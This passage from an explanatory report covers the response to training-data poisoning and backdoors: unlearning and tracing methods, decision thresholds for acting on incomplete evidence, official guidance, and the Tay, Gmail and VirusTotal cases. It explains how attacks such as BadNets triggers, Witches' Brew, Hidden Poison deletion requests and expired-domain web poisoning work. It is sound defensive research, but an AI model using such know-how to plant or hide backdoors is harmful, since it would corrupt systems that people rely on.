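Goel and colleagues compared SSD with retraining and three other methods. Fine-tuning continues training the poisoned model on the data left after removing the known poison. The "bad teacher" method trains the model to give random outputs on the known poison while keeping its old outputs on everything else. Scrub alternates between pushing the model away from its old outputs on the known poison and training it on the remaining data. The table gives their results for the BadNets attack.

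| Method | Removed BadNets at α = 10% | Change in accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No | +0.75 points | 50 minutes |
| Fine-tuning | No | +0.97 points | 11 minutes |
| Bad teacher | No | +0.29 points | 33 minutes |
| Scrub | No | +0.69 points | 17 minutes |
| SSD | Yes | −8.94 points | 2 minutes |

SSD removed the attack with only 50 of the 500 poisoned images known. Those 50 carry the same trigger as the other 450, so SSD can use them to identify the same parameters without finding the rest. But the model's accuracy on other images fell from 90.5% to about 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 3.25 points. These accuracy figures are averages over all values of $\alpha$, which had little effect on them.

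SSD failed completely on the swapped labels, even when the researchers identified all of them. They suspected that a backdoor depends on a few parameters that link the trigger to the wrong label, while confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. The ratios support this explanation. A few parameters had ratios as high as about 800 for the backdoor, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels, so there was no small group of parameters for SSD to weaken.

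SSD is also sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations and chose between them based on the model's accuracy on a validation set and the share of known poisoned samples whose classification had changed. A defender could do the same, since neither measure requires knowing which other samples are poisoned. But 50 runs at 1.8 minutes each would take 90 minutes, longer than retraining the model once. The search may still be worthwhile when retraining wouldn't work.

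Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), who also designed SSD, report in *Potion* that a newer method reduced the average drop in accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The method weakens more and more parameters until the model stops giving the known poisoned samples their false label. Stopping there avoids some unnecessary damage, but the method still relies on the attack being concentrated in a few parameters. They found that it worked well on triggers and failed on random wrong labels.

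They designed REM to handle both. It first adds new neurons to the trained network and removes the known corruption from the original part with a method that doesn't use the remaining data. It then trains on the remaining data to restore accuracy. That training would normally bring back the undiscovered corruption, so REM steers it into the new neurons and switches them off at the end. Schoepf and colleagues tested random wrong labels, swapped classes and a trigger, each with between 10% and 100% of the corruption identified. They report that REM was the only method to do well across the whole range. They did not include Witches' Brew, which doesn't fit easily on their scale of regularity because its poisoned images work together without sharing a visible pattern.

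Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also report successful repairs with only 10% of the corrupted data identified. Their method, Reload, uses the gradient of the loss on the full training set, saved at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient on the remaining data gives the gradient for the removed samples:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\text{removed}) = \nabla_\theta L(\text{all}) - \nabla_\theta L(\text{remaining}).$$

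Reload takes one step in this direction to make the model fit the removed samples less well. It then resets the parameters that seem most closely tied to those samples and fine-tunes the model on the remaining data.

Reload was designed for privacy, where a company may have to delete the samples before the repair begins. A developer investigating poison would normally still have them, so Reload's ability to work without them is less important here. Its last step, fine-tuning on the remaining data, could be a problem because with $\alpha$ at 10% that data still contains 90% of the poison. In the BadNets tests of Goel and colleagues, both retraining and fine-tuning on such data failed. Resetting the right parameters first might prevent this failure, but an attack that needs only a few samples could return during the fine-tuning. Independent tests on triggers would help determine whether the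 reset is enough.

### Knowing every poisoned sample

Finding all the poison is enough if the developer removes it and retrains from scratch, because the new model never sees it. It may not be enough for a repair that uses less compute. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that modify an existing model. The tests covered several kinds of attack on image classifiers and language models, including some that targeted particular inputs and others that made the model worse in general. The methods failed to remove the effects across these attacks, even with a fairly large amount of compute.

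One such attack was Witches' Brew. The methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested could not undo it without full retraining, even when every poisoned image had been identified. A failed repair therefore doesn't show that the list of poisoned samples was incomplete, since the unlearning method may have been too weak. Full retraining without the listed samples would help distinguish the two, because it should remove the attack if the list is complete.

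These failures are consistent with SSD's success against a BadNets attack when 10% of the poison had been found. BadNets uses a small visible patch, which is an easy case for a method that weakens a few parameters, so that success is little evidence that SSD can remove attacks that work differently.

### Removing 97 images or 403

The experiments on $\alpha$ use random selections, but tracing does not select samples at random. Δ-Influence selects them by their influence on the affected input, so it should favour those that did most to cause the wrong output. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, it found only about 97 of the 500 poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged images removed the attack.

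Li and colleagues then put the flagged images back, removed the roughly 403 poisoned images that the method had missed, and retrained again. They did the same on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Poisoned images removed | Poison success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The 97 found by Δ-Influence | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | The other 403 | 100% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | The 78 found by Δ-Influence | 0% | 71.9% |
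| CIFAR-100 | The other 47 | 100% | 72.8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing four-fifths of the poison had no effect on the attack, while removing a set containing only one-fifth of it ended the attack. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few Witches' Brew images really contribute to the wrong output and that Δ-Influence finds them. This is plausible because the attacker adjusts the images so that their average effect moves the model in the intended direction, which doesn't require each image to contribute equally.

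The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first set also contained clean images. On CIFAR-10, the researchers removed about 2,840 clean images along with the 97 poisoned ones, while the other set contained no clean images. Li and colleagues attribute the small difference in accuracy to this, but it could also have affected the attack. Some of the clean images may have supported the attacker's label, and losing them could have made the wrong output less likely. Removing just the 97 poisoned images would show whether they alone were responsible.

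Chance may also have contributed to the pattern, because Li and colleagues averaged over only three runs, and the attack can fail even on a model trained on all the poison. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, since it appeared on both datasets.

The result for the other 403 images doesn't depend on the clean images. The remaining 97 poisoned images were enough to keep the attack going, so a developer can find 81% of the poison and still fail to stop the attack if the wrong 19% remains. Which samples a developer finds can therefore matter more than how many. For this attack, recall poorly predicts whether a repair will work because it counts decisive and ineffective images equally.

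This doesn't mean that low recall is generally acceptable. When an attack uses a trigger, the model learns roughly the same rule from every poisoned image, so retraining on any sufficiently large group of missed images can restore that rule.

Removing only some of the poisoned samples can trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds samples to the training set that together have almost no effect on the model, then asks the developer to delete some of them, perhaps through a privacy request. Once the developer retrains without those samples, the remaining ones cause the model to misclassify a chosen input. Di, Douglas and colleagues designed the attack for deletion requests, but a developer who removed only part of the attacker's data during an investigation could trigger it by accident, causing the model to fail on an input it had previously classified correctly.

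### Starting from a known poisoned sample

In corrective unlearning, the developer starts with some known poisoned samples and may not have seen a bad output. As mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues found that using one of these samples to trace the others was unreliable for Witches' Brew. The next table gives their full results.

| Dataset | Starting point | Share of poison found | Poison success rate after retraining | Accuracy on clean images |
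|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Affected input | 19.4% | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Poisoned training image | 8.4% | 100% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Affected input | 62.4% | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Poisoned training image | 84.0% | 0% | 71.9% |

A search starting from the poisoned training image found only about 42 of the 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it found about 105 of the 125, more than a search starting from the affected input.

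Li and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the weak causal link between one poisoned image and another. In the luggage example, the model labels the dangerous bag "safe" because of the poisoned images. But it would label a poisoned picture of a harmless bag "safe" even without the other poisoned pictures, because the bag is harmless and many clean pictures resemble it. Influence scores for that picture may therefore lead mainly to ordinary images of safe luggage.

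This doesn't explain why the method worked on CIFAR-100. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues didn't test, is that its classes are smaller. Each has 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. If all the poisoned images came from the attacker's chosen class, as they normally do in Witches' Brew, they would make up a quarter of that class in CIFAR-100 and a tenth in CIFAR-10. A search that mostly led to images of the same class would then find more of the poison in CIFAR-100.

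A developer who has both an affected input and a known poisoned image, but doesn't know the attack type, should normally trace from the affected input.

Checking the repair also requires the affected input. On CIFAR-10, the failed repair produced a model with 90.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 91.0% for the successful repair. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that the attack still worked every time on the first model.

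## Deciding when and how to act on incomplete evidence

A developer who has traced one bad output may still not know whether poisoning caused it or whether the list of suspect samples is complete. Waiting for certainty allows time for another attack, but acting on every suspicion takes a lot of resources. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that companies define their decision thresholds before an incident. The right threshold for an action depends on the resources it requires and the harm it could prevent.

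### Three thresholds

A simple rule is to act when

$$p\,q\,L > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{qL}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that poisoning caused the error, $q$ is the probability that the action works if poisoning is the cause, $L$ is the loss the action prevents if it works, and $C$ is the cost of the action.

Suppose a company uses a face recognition model to control access to its computers, and the model has just given a stranger administrator access. If the model has a backdoor and the company does nothing, further break-ins will cost it $500,000 over the next 100 days. The figures in this example are invented.

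| Action | Cost | Chance that it works | Loss avoided | Act if the probability of poisoning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the stranger's photograph | $50 | 10% | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Open an investigation | $5,000 | 60% | $450,000 | 1.9% |
| Retrain without recently bought data | $50,000 | 80% | $500,000 | 12.5% |

Blocking the photograph rarely works, because an attacker with a trigger can use another photograph, but it costs so little that even a very weak suspicion justifies it. An investigation avoids a loss only if it finds the poison and the company then retrains successfully, so the table subtracts the $50,000 cost of retraining from the loss avoided. If the company puts the probability at 5%, it should block the photograph and investigate, but not retrain yet.

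The thresholds change a lot with the size of the possible loss. If break-ins would cost $5 million, the threshold for retraining would be 1.25%. If they would cost only $50,000, it would be 125%, so retraining wouldn't be worth its price even if the company were certain of an attack.

The rule counts an action's benefits only when poisoning is the cause. Blocking the photograph also helps if the model made an ordinary mistake, so the company should probably do it anyway. Retraining may also fix an ordinary mistake, though it can introduce new ones. Where an error could injure someone, a developer may reasonably act at a lower probability of poisoning than a calculation in dollars suggests.

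### Estimating the probability of poisoning

Most failures of AI systems don't involve an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 incidents that became public between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. The other 5%, about eight incidents, include every kind of attack, so poisoning accounts for at most 5% of the total. This is only a rough starting point, because a well-hidden attack looks like an accident and the count ends before most companies began using large language models.

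Suppose the company starts with a 2% probability of poisoning, and the unlearning test of Shan and colleagues then raises an alarm. If the test catches every attack, the probability rises to about 77% with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, or about 51% with a rate of 2%. Both are well above the invented threshold for retraining. A company that tests every trivial error starts with a far lower probability, so its probability after an alarm is also much lower.

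The starting point should also depend on where the data comes from, and official bodies differ on how easy poisoning is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies, describes two attacks on web data as reasonably straightforward. In one, the attacker buys expired web addresses that a public dataset still points to and changes the content there. Buying enough of them often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. The other attack targets Wikipedia's scheduled copies and could affect up to 6.5% of its content.

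Both judgements may be right for different companies. A company that trains on scraped web pages should start with a higher probability of poisoning than one that trains on photographs it takes and stores itself, because anyone can publish a web page but few outsiders can alter those photographs.

The NSA guidance also suggests checking how quickly a model's behaviour changes. A slow decline probably means data drift, in which the inputs gradually diverge from the training data, whereas an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This can help with attacks that damage the whole model, but a backdoor leaves average performance almost unchanged. An abrupt change can also be accidental. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would cause a sudden error.

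### Naming a supplier

The rule needs an extra term before the company uses it to accuse anyone, because a false accusation does harm of its own. Let $B$ be the benefit of naming a guilty supplier and $W$ the harm of naming an innocent one. Naming the supplier is justified if $pB > (1-p)W$, which gives

$$p > \frac{W}{B+W}.$$

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the company should accuse a supplier only when $p$, the probability that this particular supplier planted the poison, is above 90%. The precision of a tracing method doesn't directly give $p$.

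Suppose ten suppliers each provided 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and one of them planted all 500 images poisoned with the frequency trigger. In the tests described earlier, Δ-Influence found all 500 and wrongly flagged about 3,260 clean images. If those false flags were spread evenly over the clean data, the guilty supplier would have about 800 flagged images and each of the others about 330. These counts would point to the right supplier even though 87% of the flagged images are clean.

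False flags may concentrate in the class that the attacker chose. If they all fell there, and one honest supplier had provided half of that class's clean images, about 1,630 of that supplier's images would be flagged, compared with fewer than 700 from the guilty supplier. Ranking suppliers by their number of flagged images would then put an innocent supplier first.

High precision largely prevents the company from accusing an honest supplier, because a list of flagged images with almost no clean ones can't contain many from an honest supplier. In retraining, the same false flags remove only 6.6% of the clean data, and the company can put those images back later. An accusation is harder to withdraw, particularly if other customers have already stopped buying from the supplier.

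### Repairing with clean data on the list

The harm done by the clean images depends on how the repair method uses the list. Li and colleagues used the samples flagged by Δ-Influence as input to the five repair methods from the previous section. Full retraining and continued fine-tuning leave the flagged samples out, while the other three use them to change the model.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
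| Full retraining | Removed the poison and kept accuracy |
| Continued fine-tuning | Did about as well as retraining, with less computing |
| Scrub | Removed the poison but lost accuracy |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Removed the poison but lost accuracy |
| "Bad teacher" | Failed to remove the poison |

Leaving out a clean image costs the model one useful example among thousands. Scrub does more damage, because it pushes the model away from an answer that was right. SSD has a similar problem, since it may weaken parameters that the model needs for ordinary images. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, about seven in eight flagged images were clean, so both methods mostly attacked sound knowledge. (The caption to the published comparison blames the lost accuracy on false negatives, but the text blames false positives, which fits the way the methods work.)

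Li and colleagues recommend retraining or fine-tuning. Both also worked consistently on Imagenette, where fine-tuning gave notably higher accuracy than retraining.

In Goel and colleagues' BadNets tests, by contrast, SSD removed the attack with 10% of the poison known, while retraining and fine-tuning failed. Opposite errors in the lists may explain the different results. Goel and colleagues' list held only poisoned images and missed most of them, while the Δ-Influence lists contained many clean images but also the poison that the attack depended on. A developer who expects the list to contain many clean samples should therefore retrain or fine-tune, and one who expects it to miss most of the poison could try SSD. Neither test covers a list with both faults, which a weak tracing method would produce.

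Fine-tuning is often worth trying before retraining. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it took 11 minutes on average, compared with 50 for retraining. If fine-tuning works with probability $r$, trying it first takes $11 + 50(1-r)$ minutes on average, which is less than 50 whenever $r$ is above 22%. But this saves time only if the developer can tell when fine-tuning has failed. Extra caution is sensible with Witches' Brew, because Pawelczyk and colleagues found that methods short of full retraining couldn't remove it.

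### Acting now or waiting for another case

A company may want to wait for a second report, because it would raise the probability of poisoning. The access-control example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose the possible losses are spread evenly over the 100 days, so that $450,000 is still avoidable after ten days. Suppose also that a second suspicious case appears within those ten days with a probability of 60% if the model is poisoned and 5% if it isn't. These figures are also invented. The table gives the expected saving compared with doing nothing.

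| Probability of poisoning now | Retrain now | Wait ten days, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | –$10,000 | $16,000 |
| 20% | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| 50% | $150,000 | $130,000 |

At a probability of 10%, retraining at once loses money on average, but a second case would raise the probability to 57% and justify retraining. At 50%, the company would retrain after ten days even without a second case, so waiting only gives the attacker more time. Retraining at once and waiting ten days are equally good at about 22%.

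The value of waiting depends on the chance of a second case. If the attack has only one target, the company gains nothing by waiting. In the example, losses build up steadily. If the next break-in could instead cause most of the damage, waiting is much less attractive.

Extra affected inputs help more with identifying the poison than with repairing the model, so a company could retrain after one case but wait for others before blaming a supplier. Meanwhile, it can search its own logs for more cases instead of relying on users to report them.

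### Reversible steps

While a company gathers evidence, it can reduce the harm by taking reversible steps, but it should save the existing evidence first. The Coalition for Secure AI asks companies to make forensic copies before they contain an incident, including copies of the model's parameters and of any database from which the model retrieves text. It also asks them to record every containment action and who has handled the evidence. Replacing a suspect model without keeping a copy could make it impossible to trace the poisoning.

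The company can then restore an earlier version of the model. In the access-control example, suppose the older version is slightly less accurate, which costs $200 a day, and has a 70% chance of being free of the poison. Since an attack costs $5,000 a day, restoring it is worthwhile when the probability of poisoning is above

$$\frac{200}{0.7\times 5{,}000} \approx 5.7\%.$$

This is less than half the threshold for retraining. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong after a week, the company will have lost $1,400 and can switch back.

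Saved versions of the model can also help date the attack. The company can run the affected input through each one to find where the error first appears. If February's model gives the right output and March's gives the wrong one, the company can start with the data added between the two. The change doesn't prove that this data was poisoned, because retraining can change a model's answer on a difficult input without any poison. An older version may be no safer than the current one if the attacker's data was already in its training set.

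Quarantining a data source means keeping its data out of use without deleting it. This can stop the bad output immediately in a retrieval system, but it protects only future versions of a trained classifier. A company can suspend a supplier's deliveries this way without publicly accusing the supplier.

The community playbook *LLM Data Poisoning* matches the response to the strength of the evidence. If there are suspect records but no confirmed effect on the system in use, it recommends that staff stop taking in new data within 30 minutes and continue a limited investigation. If outputs are poisoned or staff no longer trust the model, it recommends returning to a known good version immediately. The playbook carries little authority, but the order is sensible because each response is more disruptive than the one before and requires stronger evidence.

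Goel and colleagues point out that developers may prefer to update a model rather than abruptly stop using it, because they need to keep a service running. As a compromise, the company in the example could let the model keep admitting ordinary users while a person checks every grant of administrator access. Added monitoring takes few resources, but it helps only if the company records enough to investigate the next failure.

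### Checking a repair with one affected input

Microsoft warns that an AI system may produce different outputs from the same prompt, so seeing an attack fail once after a repair does not show that the repair worked, though it usually would in traditional computer security. The developer should therefore repeat the input many times on both the old model and the repaired one, and compare how often each fails.

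An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, but retraining it can change the answer by chance. In Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet tests, Witches' Brew fooled a newly trained network in 80% of trials. A developer who retrained without removing any of the poison would have seen a correct output about one time in five. Switching to a different type of network could make this false success even more likely, because the attack often fails on types it wasn't made for.

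To reduce the role of chance, the developer can train several models with the suspect data and several without it, keeping everything else the same. If most of the models trained with the data get the input wrong and none of the others do, removing the data probably made the difference. The developer can also remove an equal number of randomly chosen images with the same labels instead. If that also corrects the output, the developer has no good reason to think that the flagged images were responsible.

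Even a reliable correction of one input says little about a backdoor. The developer wants the poison success rate to be close to zero. Suppose $n$ randomly chosen attack inputs all give the right output after the repair. The highest success rate consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, is

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Attack inputs tested, all correct | Poison success rate could still be as high as |
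|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

If only one input is tested, the attack might still work almost every time. Confirming that its success rate is below 5%, the standard that Li and colleagues use, takes about 59 inputs. Altered copies of one image don't count as separate tests, since the attack is likely to succeed or fail on all of them together.

The situation is worse than the table shows because the developer chose which training samples to remove by their influence on the affected input. The model is therefore more likely to handle that input correctly than other attack inputs. Samples that influence the model's output on a different image with the same trigger may still be in the training set.

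Goel and colleagues measured their repairs on all the inputs that the corruption affected. They acknowledge that a developer may be unable to identify these inputs, particularly when the attacker hides the true target or tries to reduce accuracy everywhere. In a real investigation, developers therefore often cannot use this measure.

A developer can look for more of these inputs by running stored inputs through both the old model and the repaired one, then having a person examine those that only the old model gave the attacker's label. Some will have changed label only because they lie near the boundary between two classes, but others may contain the trigger. The developer can also run a trigger-reconstruction method such as Neural Cleanse on both models. Finding a small trigger in the old model and none in the repaired one is evidence that the repair worked, but only for the kinds of trigger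 the method can find. Neither check will find an attack that nobody has used yet and whose trigger the method can't reconstruct.

For an attack with one target, only the affected input matters, so if several retrained models consistently produce the correct output for it, that is strong evidence that the repair worked. But the developer seldom knows whether the attack had one target or a trigger, so it is safer to treat the repair as provisional. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before the model returns to use, then restoring it gradually with closer monitoring.

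### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance mostly covers the period before an attack. The NSA advises organisations to keep a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, in a form that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. The person who makes each change should sign it. Dataset publishers should also attach to each item a hash, which is a short code calculated from the item's contents. Users can recalculate the code when they download the item and discard anything that doesn't match. Pages scraped from the open web often have no original version to compare against, so the NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites.

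The guidance's one firm rule for suspected tampering is that if the training database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database. The organisation doesn't need to see a bad output or estimate the probability of poisoning first. This low threshold makes sense because stopping early takes less work than repairing a finished model. But a valid certificate shows only that nobody has altered the data since it was signed, and the data may already have been poisoned by then.

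The guidance also recommends adding clean training data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that such dilution doesn't protect language models. The guidance says that adding data can't help a model that has already finished training.

NIST AI 100-2 E2025 describes different defenses for different types of poisoning attack. Monitoring a model's ordinary performance can usually reveal attacks that damage the whole model, though NIST would prefer to stop them during training. NIST calls attacks that target a few chosen inputs notoriously difficult to defend against, and recommends restricting access to training data, checking the data and recording its origin. For backdoors, it lists ways to clean the data, reconstruct triggers and inspect finished models. It warns that most of these methods were designed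 for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that spectral signatures and activation clustering failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

Another defence that NIST describes could reduce the need for tracing. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned sample can corrupt only one vote. If 30 of 50 models vote for the right answer and 20 for the attacker's, the attacker would have to poison at least five more parts to produce a tie. However, each model is trained on less data, which can make it less accurate.

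Citing Shan and colleagues, NIST recommends tracing as an additional layer of defence after an attack is detected in a model in use. For repairing a backdoored model, it mentions removing parts of the network, retraining and fine-tuning. It doesn't set a level of evidence for any of these steps.

The Coalition for Secure AI gives a fuller procedure to follow after detection. Staff should remove the poisoned data, return to a secure version of the model, test whether the attack still works, and get approval from senior managers at key stages of the recovery. They may also have legal duties to report the incident, which vary between countries and industries.

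Its sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data is much less detailed. A program first scans the dataset for unusual labels or changes in distribution, and a person then reviews the scores and decides whether poisoning is likely. The playbook doesn't specify what should convince the reviewer. It also starts from the training data, so it doesn't explain how to trace a single bad output to the samples responsible. A company that adopts it would have to add a tracing method and set its own thresholds.

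### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

NIST describes three real cases of poisoning, all against systems that kept learning from new data after release. The first was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it through their conversations within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline immediately. Tay's posts were public, so anyone could see that something was wrong without a sophisticated test.

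At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In the third case, someone tried to make VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, misclassify a ransomware family. They submitted many similar but not identical samples of it through a popular platform for sharing viruses.

NIST doesn't explain how anyone first noticed the attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal, or whether investigators traced individual errors to particular samples. Both attacks involved a large or repetitive flow of submissions, which the operators could in principle have noticed before finding any misclassified files. Because these systems learned continuously, their operators could also have stopped taking in new data and restored a recent version, with little need to identify each poisoned sample. Responding is harder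 for a developer who bought a dataset once, trained one model on it and now has a single unexplained error. That developer has no suspicious flow to examine and perhaps no earlier version to restore.
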